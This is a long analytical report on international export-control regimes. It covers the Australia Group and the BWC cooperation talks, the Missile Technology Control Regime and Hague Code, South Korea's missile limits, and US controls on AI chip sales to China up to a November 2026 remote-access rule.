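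In its early years, the Australia Group did not stop Libya from building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta with help from a network of Western companies, including a West German firm. Exposure of the plant led governments to tighten their controls in the late 1980s. In the early 1990s, the group added biological goods to its controls after evidence emerged that weapons programs were acquiring them.

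Members now keep five common control lists. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, describes them as covering:

- chemicals from which a weapons program could make its agents;
- dual-use equipment and plants for making chemicals, with related technology and software;
- dual-use biological equipment, with related technology and software;
- human and animal disease agents, and toxins;
- plant disease agents.

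A listed good can be exported, but only with a license. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), a government refuses a license if it judges that the goods are intended for a weapons program or terrorism, or if it sees a significant risk of diversion. It considers the buyer's record, the stated use, any middlemen and the receiving country's export controls. A catch-all rule, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, can also require a license for unlisted goods.

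The Australia Group's no-undercut policy requires the same kind of consultation after a refusal as the nuclear suppliers' denial notices do. It does not cover refusals under the catch-all rule, so an exporter in one country might still win an order for an unlisted item after another country has blocked the sale.

The Australia Group decides by consensus. Australia permanently chairs it and provides its secretariat, which gives the group continuity but makes it depend heavily on one government. Brockmann finds that it has agreed on changes to its control lists more consistently than the other supplier groups. It probably helps that its members are like-minded. Russia, which can block decisions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has never joined the Australia Group.

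Membership has grown from the original 15 countries to 42, plus the European Union, although only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. An applicant must be a member in good standing of both conventions, have effective export controls, and make, export or transship controlled goods. Without joining, other governments can declare that they follow the rules. The Australia Group (2026) reports that Kazakhstan did so in 2015 and Albania and Montenegro in 2025. Some governments may be reluctant to make this declaration because following rules without a vote looks like second-class membership.

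The Australia Group's effect on weapons programs is hard to measure. In *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), a booklet from Romania's National Agency for Export Controls, the group's chair claimed that its lists had "significantly restricted" opportunities for would-be proliferators, but the booklet has no count of delayed or abandoned programs. The Bureau of Export Administration found controlled disease agents available in a dozen places outside the group, including Brazil, China, India and Iran. Controlled equipment, used mostly to make food and medicines, was also widely available outside the group.

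American officials also wanted to distance the United States from biological weapons programs, even if buyers could find another seller. To that extent, the controls were a form of self-restraint, like the American ban on selling voice-print analyzers to repressive governments.

### The dispute over peaceful trade

Members of the biological convention have a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, as UNODA's *International Cooperation and Assistance* sets out. Under Article X, they must also avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development. Article XI of the chemical convention bars members from restricting trade with one another in ways incompatible with their obligations under that convention.

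Iran, Pakistan and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement argue that the Australia Group breaks these promises. Because they have renounced the weapons, they believe they should be able to buy chemicals, laboratory equipment and medical technology on the same terms as everyone else. They also object that a private group of mostly wealthy countries judges them in secret, under rules they had no vote on. Developing countries make much the same complaint about access against the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but in the Australia Group's case the sellers have accepted the same ban as the buyers.

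The objectors can also cite a promise that Australia made on the group's behalf in August 1992, as negotiators were finishing the chemical convention. Australia told them that the group's members would review their export controls, with the aim of removing them for convention members that fully complied. The group kept its common controls after the convention took effect. Its defenders can answer that the promise depended on full compliance, which a signature alone does not establish. Even so, countries that expected the controls to disappear had reason to feel misled.

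Iraqi chemical attacks killed or injured tens of thousands of Iranians, and Western companies had supplied some of the materials. The Australia Group, founded in response, now discusses Iran as a proliferation concern, alongside Russia and North Korea. This history helps explain why Iranian diplomats find lectures about responsible trade hard to accept, though it does not show that Iran's present purchases are harmless.

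The Australia Group replies that its controls affect sales only to a few countries where there is evidence of interest in these weapons or a risk of diversion to terrorists. It also points to the conventions' bans on helping anyone acquire the weapons. That legal argument is strong, because a supplier that sold equipment to a suspected weapons laboratory could not defend itself by citing Article X when Article III of the same convention forbids such help.

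Figures on refusals are scarce because the Australia Group keeps its refusal notices confidential. The best figures available for this report are from the United States in fiscal year 1998, when exporters applied for 509 licenses for biological goods worth $85 million. The Bureau of Export Administration approved 484 applications, or about 95%, returned 17 without action and denied two. The bureau said it was incorrect to claim that the controls discriminate against developing countries.

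These numbers make it unlikely that formal refusals did broad damage to trade. But they cover only one country and one year, do not identify the destinations and, like the nuclear suppliers' figures, omit orders that buyers never placed. Two denials out of 509 would matter more if both were for equipment for the same country's main vaccine plant.

Members of the chemical convention can also show more easily than members of the biological convention that they aren't making banned weapons. They can point to OPCW inspections, although inspectors can miss hidden stocks, as they did in Syria. The biological convention has no comparable inspection body. Suppliers therefore have a better case for relying on their own judgment about biological goods, but any supplier that opposes inspections is partly responsible for their absence.

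Governments could reduce some of the remaining unfairness without abolishing controls by explaining refusals when this would not expose intelligence sources, and by letting buyers respond to the suspicion. Creating a body with the power to overrule refusals would be riskier, because a supplier might have to choose between revealing an informant and approving a dangerous sale.

The dispute has spread to the UN General Assembly, where China sponsored resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology. Many governments understood them as criticism of all the supplier groups. Every Australia Group country voted against them or abstained. Kazakhstan, which had promised to follow the group's rules, supported all three. Its votes suggest that a government can accept export controls in practice and still resent how they are made.

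Acceptance of the Australia Group has grown for practical reasons. In 2004 the Security Council required all states to control such exports, and Brockmann notes that most countries that have set up new export control systems since then have used some version of the group's lists. This makes the rules more uniform, and it also means that more governments apply rules they did not help write.

### The cooperation talks of 2025 and 2026

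Members of the biological convention are trying to settle part of this argument by offering more help with peaceful biology. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's mandate, as given in BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), includes recommending a cooperation mechanism "open to all States Parties". Progress on this point was key to reaching consensus in 2022, according to CBW Events' *International cooperation and assistance at WG6* (2025).

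The proposed mechanism would have a small steering group, a wider advisory group and a trust fund. A scientific advisory body would operate alongside it, and delegates would continue separate discussions on verification. The Australia Group's members endorsed work on both the mechanism and the scientific advisory body in June 2026. They give up less by supporting cooperation than they would by ceding control over licenses, and cooperation could still bring poorer countries useful laboratories and training.

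Export refusals remained one of the hardest subjects when negotiators met in Geneva in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the researcher Richard Guthrie, describes a familiar division between some importing countries, which wanted a way to challenge refusals, and exporters, which wanted to keep the final decision. India and Norway led small-group talks on the issue. Delegates agreed on a paragraph about transfer restrictions by recalling what earlier conferences had accepted, but they still disputed one of its two sub-paragraphs.

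Delegations also disagreed about how to finance the fund. India pointed out that all members were originally going to pay for it through compulsory contributions, and that supporters had settled for voluntary ones to win consensus. The United States then objected to language that would let donors other than member states contribute. The Netherlands warned that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not. Apart from the United States, every delegation that spoke on the point in the plenary session favored a wider pool of donors, so this dispute was not between rich and poor countries.

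By the end of the session delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally. But the agreed paragraphs bind nobody unless members accept the whole document, so delegates were further from a deal than they might appear. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States was also blocking some passages. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding".

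The working group's final scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates in a video message that the convention still had no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance. Delegates had five days to finish a text for the convention's 2027 review conference.

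## Missile export controls and the Hague Code of Conduct

The Australia Group's members restrict trade in goods that can be used to make chemical and biological weapons, which they have all renounced. No treaty bans missiles in general, however, and several of the governments that restrict missile exports have some of the largest missile forces in the world. In 2002, they and dozens of other states adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code under which every subscriber promises some restraint, whether or not it has missiles.

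### The control regime of 1987

On 16 April 1987 Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a supplier group for missiles. It now has 35 members, which apply shared guidelines through their own export laws. The regime's original aim was to keep other countries from getting missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and by 1993 this aim also covered missiles that could carry chemical and biological weapons.

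The MTCR's published guidelines sort goods into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a payload of 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, along with their major components and the facilities for making them. Members apply a "strong presumption of denial" to these goods, meaning they refuse an export unless they have a strong reason to allow it. Exceptions are supposed to be rare and to require binding assurances from the buyer's government. The guidelines allow no exceptions for production facilities "until further notice".

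Category II covers less sensitive goods, such as materials, parts, dual-use equipment, and missiles that can fly 300 kilometers but only with a lighter payload. Governments judge these exports case by case. If they conclude that the buyer intends to use an item to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the presumption of denial also applies.

The threshold is based on a rough picture of a new nuclear state's first missile. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained that a fairly crude bomb weighs about 500 kilograms and that 300 kilometers is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where a nuclear war seemed likely (Spector 2018, *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*). The security scholar Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu thinks a first bomb would weigh closer to 1,000 kilograms, so the negotiators chose a cautious figure (*The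 Missile Technology Control Regime*, a critical assessment in Arms Control Today for the regime's twentieth anniversary).

The threshold depends on what a machine can do, so it also covers machines that were not built to carry nuclear weapons. For example, a rocket that can put a 500-kilogram weather satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead of that weight much farther than 300 kilometers. A handbook from the MTCR (2017) therefore lists space launchers in Category I. The guidelines are not meant to impede national space programs that "could not contribute" to delivering nuclear weapons, but few launchers can meet that condition. However, a launcher is not a complete missile. Egeli (2016), in *Missile proliferation*, notes that some propellants and the technology for re-entering the atmosphere are specific to missiles, so suppliers could concentrate on controlling those.

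Large drones raise a similar problem. The American Global Hawk flies long reconnaissance missions with cameras and radar, but its range and payload put it in Category I. The F-16 fighter can carry a nuclear bomb, but the guidelines exclude manned aircraft.

### Denial without a shared ban

The United States, Russia, Britain and France all belong to the MTCR and have long-range nuclear missiles. The guidelines do not restrict members' possession of such missiles. Spector, who thinks highly of the regime, concedes that it has rarely constrained the major nuclear powers. The guidelines do not exempt sales between members, yet the United States has supplied Britain with Trident missiles, which far exceed the threshold.

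The complaint about unequal possession is stronger for missiles than for nuclear weapons under the NPT. A supplier that refuses to sell an NPT member an uninspected enrichment plant can cite the buyer's own promise not to build a bomb, but most countries have made no such promise about missiles. Egeli considers it "clearly hypocritical" for the United States, Russia, China and India to develop hypersonic missiles while demanding restraint from others, and he complains that Israel has comparatively easy access to missile technology. He still wants to keep export controls because some governments will not cooperate voluntarily.

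New members often had to give up more than the founders did. The United States supported several applicants only on the condition that they scrap their Category I missiles, and South Africa also had to end a space launcher program with military potential. But Ukraine kept the right to produce missiles when it joined in 1998, and India joined in 2016 without giving up its own.

The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) had chances to accept a broader limit. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, giving up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Soviet officials suggested opening it to all countries. *Origins and Development of the Hague Code of Conduct* (Van Diepen 2022), a history by a former US nonproliferation official, recounts that the first Bush administration studied the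 idea and rejected it. Officials doubted they could negotiate or verify a global ban and worried about its effect on export controls. In 1993 Canada reportedly proposed a treaty banning medium-range missiles, but by 1995 no other MTCR member supported it. The American-Soviet treaty ended in 2019.

### What the controls achieved

The regime's supporters most often cite Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. Van Diepen credits the MTCR with cutting off technology that Western countries had been supplying, mostly by accident. But NTI, an American nonproliferation organization, also mentions the loss of Iraqi funding and reports that the United States transferred computer and nuclear technology in exchange for the program's end. Sidhu gives at least as much weight to political change in Argentina and better relations with its neighbors. Van Diepen and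 Spector date the program's end to 1990, while NTI dates it to 1993. Denial probably mattered a good deal, because the project depended on imports, but Argentina also had new political reasons to stop and received American technology for doing so.

Van Diepen also credits the controls with contributing to Brazil's renunciation of military ballistic missiles in 1995 and with stalling Libya's own missile development. Spector's longer list includes South Africa and Taiwan, though he acknowledges that outside events helped in virtually every case. In his view, the regime gave diplomats a standard to press for when a new government or the end of the Cold War created an opening. This is more believable than the claim that export controls alone ended these programs.

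The controls worked less well once suppliers outside the group took over. North Korea copied Soviet-built Scud missiles obtained from Egypt, then sold the ability to produce them to Egypt, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. According to Van Diepen, Pakistan's program stagnated after 1987 until China revived it in the early 1990s with M-11 missiles and the means to make them. Sidhu also reports that the missiles went to Pakistan, but Spector counts a 1992 Chinese decision not to transfer M-11s as a success for the regime.

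Iran's case exposed a weakness in the Category I threshold. In the early 1990s China supplied Iran with solid-fuel and guidance technology for missiles too small to meet the threshold, and Iran used what it learned to build larger ones.

Sidhu argues that the MTCR may even have helped some missile programs by giving their supporters an argument against dependence on foreigners. His evidence includes missile tests by Israel, India and Pakistan between 1987 and 1989. These tests are doubtful evidence, since a missile that flew in 1988 was almost certainly under development before the regime existed. An official Indian justification for the country's missile program is better evidence, because it listed reducing vulnerability to embargoes among the program's aims, but it may show only how officials defended a program they already wanted.

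The number of states with ballistic missiles is modestly encouraging. Brockmann and Héau, in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, report that 34 states had them in 2002 and at least 27 in 2022. Much of the decline came from countries retiring old Soviet missiles, and the remaining states deployed more types than before. Knox (2017), a University of Pennsylvania paper, compiled data on every country's ballistic missiles and concludes that the MTCR slowed their spread. Such data can show that few countries acquired missiles, but not how many more would have without export controls.

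The hardest cases, North Korea and Iran, have become worse. The *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting* (2026) reports that North Korea fired more than 25 ballistic missiles in the first five months of 2026, and condemns both countries for supplying ballistic missiles to Russia. Russia has belonged to the MTCR since 1995, but the guidelines restrict only members' sales, not their purchases. UN Security Council resolutions do forbid the North Korean transfers, but Russia has ignored them.

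### How criticism led to the Hague Code

By the late 1990s, several European members of the MTCR wanted to answer the criticism that a small group of suppliers had no legitimate authority over other countries' missiles. They also wanted commitments about possession to accompany the controls on supply, as existed for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. North Korea's launch of a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998 gave them another argument, because it showed how much progress a country could make on missiles despite the controls. The United States had considered such ideas unrealistic and a distraction from the MTCR, but dropped its opposition in mid-1999.

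MTCR members agreed on a first draft of the code in October 2000. European governments then took the text to other countries. 86 countries attended a meeting in Paris in February 2002, and 96 attended a second in Madrid that June. Van Diepen explains that the members kept control of the drafting partly to protect export controls, which some governments had tried to weaken during talks on chemical and biological weapons. Countries outside the group did win some changes. The final text does not endorse the MTCR, which many of them would have refused to endorse.

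Subscribers to the Hague Code got little in return for restraint. Early drafts offered incentives to countries that gave up missiles, but the drafters feared that states with suspect programs would exploit the offers. The final text therefore says only that subscribers "may wish to consider" cooperating with one another.

The drafters also decided against a ban because states that relied on missiles would not give them up. But approving missiles for everyone would have encouraged their spread. On 25 and 26 November 2002, 93 states launched the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it and no inspectors check compliance.

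The full text of the Code, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Ballistic Missile Code of Conduct Launching Conference, The Hague, November 25-26*, has three main parts. In the first, subscribers make a general promise to exercise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce their holdings "where possible". They also agree not to help missile programs in countries that might be developing such weapons in breach of their treaty obligations, so the Code includes some denial as well as restraint.

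The second part requires each subscriber to make an annual declaration that outlines its policies on ballistic missiles and space launchers and gives the number and general type it launched in the previous year. The drafters wrote "policies" instead of "programs" so that countries without missiles would also have something to report. Subscribers may invite foreign observers to their launch sites, as France did at its spaceport in French Guiana in 2022.

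Under the third part, subscribers notify one another before they launch a ballistic missile or a space rocket. A notice should include the general type of missile or rocket, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction of flight. A government that receives a notice is less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

| | Missile Technology Control Regime | Hague Code |
|---|---|---|
| **Began** | 1987, with 7 members | 2002, with 93 subscribers |
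| **Who can join** | States that all existing members accept | Any state |
| **What it covers** | Ballistic and cruise missiles, drones, space launchers, and their parts | Ballistic missiles and space launchers |
| **Limits on a state's own missiles** | None in the guidelines | "Maximum possible restraint" |
| **Limits on helping others** | Presumption of denial for Category I | No help to programs linked to illegal weapons |

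The two arrangements complement each other in principle. The MTCR's export controls make missiles harder to get, while the Code gives suppliers and the countries they refuse to supply the same duties and the same vote. The Code therefore addresses the complaint about unequal possession better than the MTCR could alone.

The Hague Code of Conduct places the same duties on every subscriber, largely because those duties are light. When the code was introduced, John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, said that the United States did not read the promise of restraint as limiting steps needed for its national security, and that it reserved the right to launch missiles in wartime without notice. Any other subscriber can read the text the same way. It is hard to think of a missile program that a government would have to cancel under that reading, so the promise does little to change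 what states do. The launch notices are more useful because other governments can see whether a subscriber sends them.

### Who subscribes and who reports

The Code had 145 subscribers by August 2026, according to *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), a page on nonproliferation.eu, the site of an EU-funded project that promotes the Code. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India have subscribed, but China, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have not. Iran, Syria, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are also absent from the project's list, as is Brazil, which belongs to the MTCR. Smith (2017) concluded in *The Hague Code of Conduct* that membership had grown without reaching the states that mattered most and that the Code's substance had not developed at all.

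Votes at the United Nations suggest wider approval of the Code, although voting for a resolution commits a government to very little. The General Assembly supported the Code by 161 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions, in 2004, and by 167 to 2, with 9 abstentions, in 2022. Iran was one of the two opponents in 2022.

The share of subscribers filing annual declarations rose from about a third in 2005 to more than two-thirds a few years later, according to nonproliferation.eu's *20 years of HCoC* (2022). Much of the increase came after subscribers introduced a simplified form for countries with nothing to declare. Those forms show political support but contain no information about missiles. The same brief calls reporting by states with missiles or launchers "perfectly satisfactory", but outsiders cannot check this because the declarations and detailed reporting rates are not public.

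The Code's most serious omission is cruise missiles, which fly through the atmosphere like aircraft. Brockmann and Héau count only three states that had them in 2002 and at least 25 in 2022. The MTCR covers cruise missiles, but efforts to add them to the Code have failed because its subscribers decide by consensus. The Code still did not cover them when VCDNP reported on a workshop about it in February 2026.

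China's test of a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific in the summer of 2026 showed the value of notices and the limits of the Code. China had warned Australia, Japan and New Zealand, but the United States complained that its warning came only a few hours ahead and lacked detail. On 11 August the United States and forty other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. China's ambassador rejected the statement as political and said China was not bound by the Code. The forty-one countries were also asking for more than they had promised one another under the Code, which sets no deadline for notices.

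Russia is a subscriber, and its missile attacks on Ukraine have strained the Code. The 2022 annual meeting ended early after delegates could not agree on how to mention the invasion, but subscribers continued to exchange launch notices.

### South Korea's limits, 1979–2021

South Korea accepted much tighter limits than anything in the Hague Code, years before the MTCR existed. In 1979 the United States agreed to help with its missile technology, and South Korea agreed to restrict the range and payload of its missiles. Kim (2021) explains in *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* that Washington wanted to prevent South Korea from building a nuclear force. South Korea had ended a nuclear weapons program only a few years earlier.

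The two governments relaxed the limits in steps, which Carnegie Endowment's *Solid Ambitions* (2020) and Open Nuclear Network's *Termination of the Revised ROK Missile Guidelines* describe:

| Year | Maximum range | Maximum payload | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg | |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg | South Korea joined the MTCR |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg | |
| 2017 | 800 km | None | |
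| 2020 | 800 km | None | South Korea could build solid-fuel space launchers |
| 2021 | None | None | The agreement ended |

The arrangement combined self-restraint with denial. South Korea agreed to forgo missiles it might have built, and the United States used its technology and protection to obtain that promise. South Korea still has no nuclear weapons, but the alliance and its NPT membership could explain that even without the missile limits.

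North Korea accepted no matching limit, which made South Korea's restraint harder to sustain. In 1979 the North had not yet flight-tested a Scud. South Korea asked for the 2012 increase after North Korea sank a South Korean warship and shelled a South Korean island in 2010. An 800-kilometer missile could reach all of North Korea from the southern city of Daegu. The United States agreed to drop the payload limit in 2017, when the North was rapidly improving its own missiles.

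That change also weakened the range limit, because a missile flies farther with a lighter load. South Korea soon began testing the Hyunmoo-4, which reportedly carries about 2,000 kilograms for 800 kilometers. With half that load, it would fly more than 1,000 kilometers. The limits applied to ballistic missiles, so South Korea could also get around them with cruise missiles. NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview* lists cruise missiles with ranges that could reach 1,500 kilometers.

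The limits on rockets also had a drawback for the United States. Wilson and Swope (2025) argue in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* that Washington interpreted the MTCR so strictly that it would not encourage new space launch programs even in friendly member states, and that this pushed South Korea toward Russian suppliers. By 2020 South Korea said it wanted solid-fuel launchers to put surveillance satellites into orbit cheaply, so that it could watch the North without relying on American satellites.

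When the agreement ended in May 2021, the South Korean politician Chung Sye-kyun celebrated "complete missile sovereignty". The Carnegie Endowment had noted the previous year that doubts about American protection were reviving debate in Seoul over nuclear weapons. Better conventional missiles could weaken the case for nuclear weapons by giving South Korea another way to deter the North, but they could also deliver nuclear weapons if South Korea built them.

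### The United States reinterprets the rules

The United States has also eased its own export rules, starting with drones. In March 2018 it proposed looser MTCR treatment for some of them. On 24 July 2020 it adopted a similar policy unilaterally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. The United States would treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometers per hour as Category II, so their export would no longer face a strong presumption of denial. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk among the drones affected. The Biden administration kept the policy.

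In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the easing to some Category I missiles and space launchers for partners with strong export controls. On 15 September 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. This could allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025). The United States changed how it applied the control lists without changing the lists themselves.

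The technical argument for treating drones differently is good. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), written while he was still at the State Department, Christopher Ford argues that many drones meet the Category I definition without posing the nuclear threat the MTCR was meant to address. A slow drone is easier to shoot down than a ballistic missile, and it makes little sense to restrict it more tightly than a fighter that can carry a nuclear bomb.

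That argument does not cover the missiles and space launchers in the January 2025 policy, which the MTCR's founders did have in mind. Wilson and Swope defend that change by arguing that the United States had turned the guidelines' presumption of denial into near-automatic refusal, even for close allies without weapons of mass destruction. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further and describes the targeted spread of American missiles and drones as "part of the solution". On this view, the controls are now meant to determine which side has missiles rather than to keep missiles rare.

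Critics can fairly object that the United States is loosening the rules where they cost it sales. An American official told Reuters that the 2025 policy would make the country "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. The Washington Institute (2025) supported the change but noted that the administration had not set out clear principles on which drones it would sell and to whom. Countries refused American drones under the old interpretation of the rules have reason to ask whether the danger was as great as they were told.

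The guidelines leave each export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government, so the United States can argue that it has broken no commitment. But Russia or any other member could use the same clause to justify an exception for a missile it wants to sell. Amending the guidelines together would avoid that problem but require Russia's consent. Wilson and Swope propose that the other members learn to operate without Russia or form a new group. Either course would make reform easier but would weaken one of the few commitments Russia has made about missile exports.

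## United States controls on AI chips for China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of chips for training and running AI models. These controls resemble CoCom's embargo against the Soviet bloc and China from 1949 to 1994 more than they resemble the work of today's supplier groups.

CoCom had no treaty. Its members met in Paris and worked from three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods. Any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item. Members gave up sales but did not limit their own use of the technology or ask the Soviet Union for a promise in return. A buyer of nuclear fuel can usually qualify by accepting safeguards, but the Soviet Union had no way to qualify for general access to Western computers.

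The embargo probably slowed Soviet computing, though Soviet choices did too. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 computers. The first copies appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the originals. Copying saved some design work, but it left Soviet engineers following old American designs.

A single company could also defeat an export ban that every participating government had agreed to. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers for making quieter submarine propellers. Congress later punished both companies, although Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived.

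CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a poor tool for restricting chips because, as Goswami notes, its consensus rule lets any member, including Russia, block changes to the control lists. The United States therefore wrote its chip rules alone and asked the other important suppliers to follow.

### The stated aims

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies. Now, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. The first chip controls came three weeks later.

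The official reasons were narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules for the Commerce Department, cited China's military modernization and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on civilian companies' technology, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons, and that China wanted such models to surpass American military power. It also cited a 2018 law that treats American leadership in technology as necessary for national security.

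A concern about weapons would justify refusing chips to China's armed forces and their suppliers, but the controls cover every company with its headquarters in China. Officials can answer that military-civil fusion makes sales to civilian buyers unsafe too. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would write the same rule, however, so the wording alone does not show which aim matters more. Some later plans propose using the lead to slow AI development at home, but none of these statements does.

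### How a chip is classified

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that had high processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and were legal to sell to China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

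In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied on two measures:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. A chip handles short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives roughly the same score in either format. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 15,832 (1,979 × 8), and about 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 15,824 (989 × 16).

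Exporting a chip to China requires a license if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also require one if their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Without this second rule, a buyer could combine many small, efficient chips instead. The H100 has a die area of about 814 square millimeters and a performance density of 19.4, well above the 5.92 threshold.

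A less strict tier of controls begins at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a performance density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below these thresholds. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and its performance density is about 2.9.

Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Bandwidth matters a great deal for running a trained model, and the H20 had more of it than the H100. In January 2026 BIS added a bandwidth limit to its criteria for which chips could qualify for sale to China. The table applies the current rules to five chips, using the manufacturers' published specifications.

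| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | License policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licenses available since August 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just within these limits.

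### From a China rule to a worldwide rule

The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies abroad. Since November 2023, a data center in Singapore or Malaysia has needed a license for advanced chips if its parent company is headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated this requirement two and a half years later in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which suggests that exporters were still unsure about it. In December 2024, BIS tightened controls on chipmaking tools and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need.

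In its last week, the Biden administration extended chip licensing to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also imposed the first controls on model weights, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned. Close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access to chips, most other countries would have faced limits on the number they could get, and China would have remained shut out. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the aim as ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

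That aim went well beyond keeping chips from a military rival, since most of the countries facing limits were not rivals. Industry and several allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Sales reopen

The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 chip would now need a license. In July it said it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the United States wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

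This theory contradicts Sullivan's. If Chinese companies depend on American chips, the United States keeps its customers and some leverage, but it also supplies a rival's AI industry. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the only addiction Chinese leaders would tolerate was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. In his view, they would buy American chips only until Chinese companies could replace them. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers and so benefits from the controls. Nvidia, which argued for sales, had at least as much money at stake.

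Chhabra asked senators on 2 December 2025 to resist sales of the H200 to China. Six days later President Trump announced that he would allow them, in return for a 25% share for the government. On the same day the Justice Department described its case against a smuggling network that had shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms that January. An exporter must show that:

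- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders;
- shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory has tested the chips;
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses them remotely.

BIS wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. This aims to preserve a lead, but a smaller one than Sullivan sought, because it would let China have up to one H200 for every two sold in the United States. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, which the same administration had blocked nine months earlier. Such a large change is hard to explain by new evidence about military risk.

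Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told agents that H200s were not permitted. In February, Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from the new licenses.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other companies' data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies from China or any other country under an American arms embargo.

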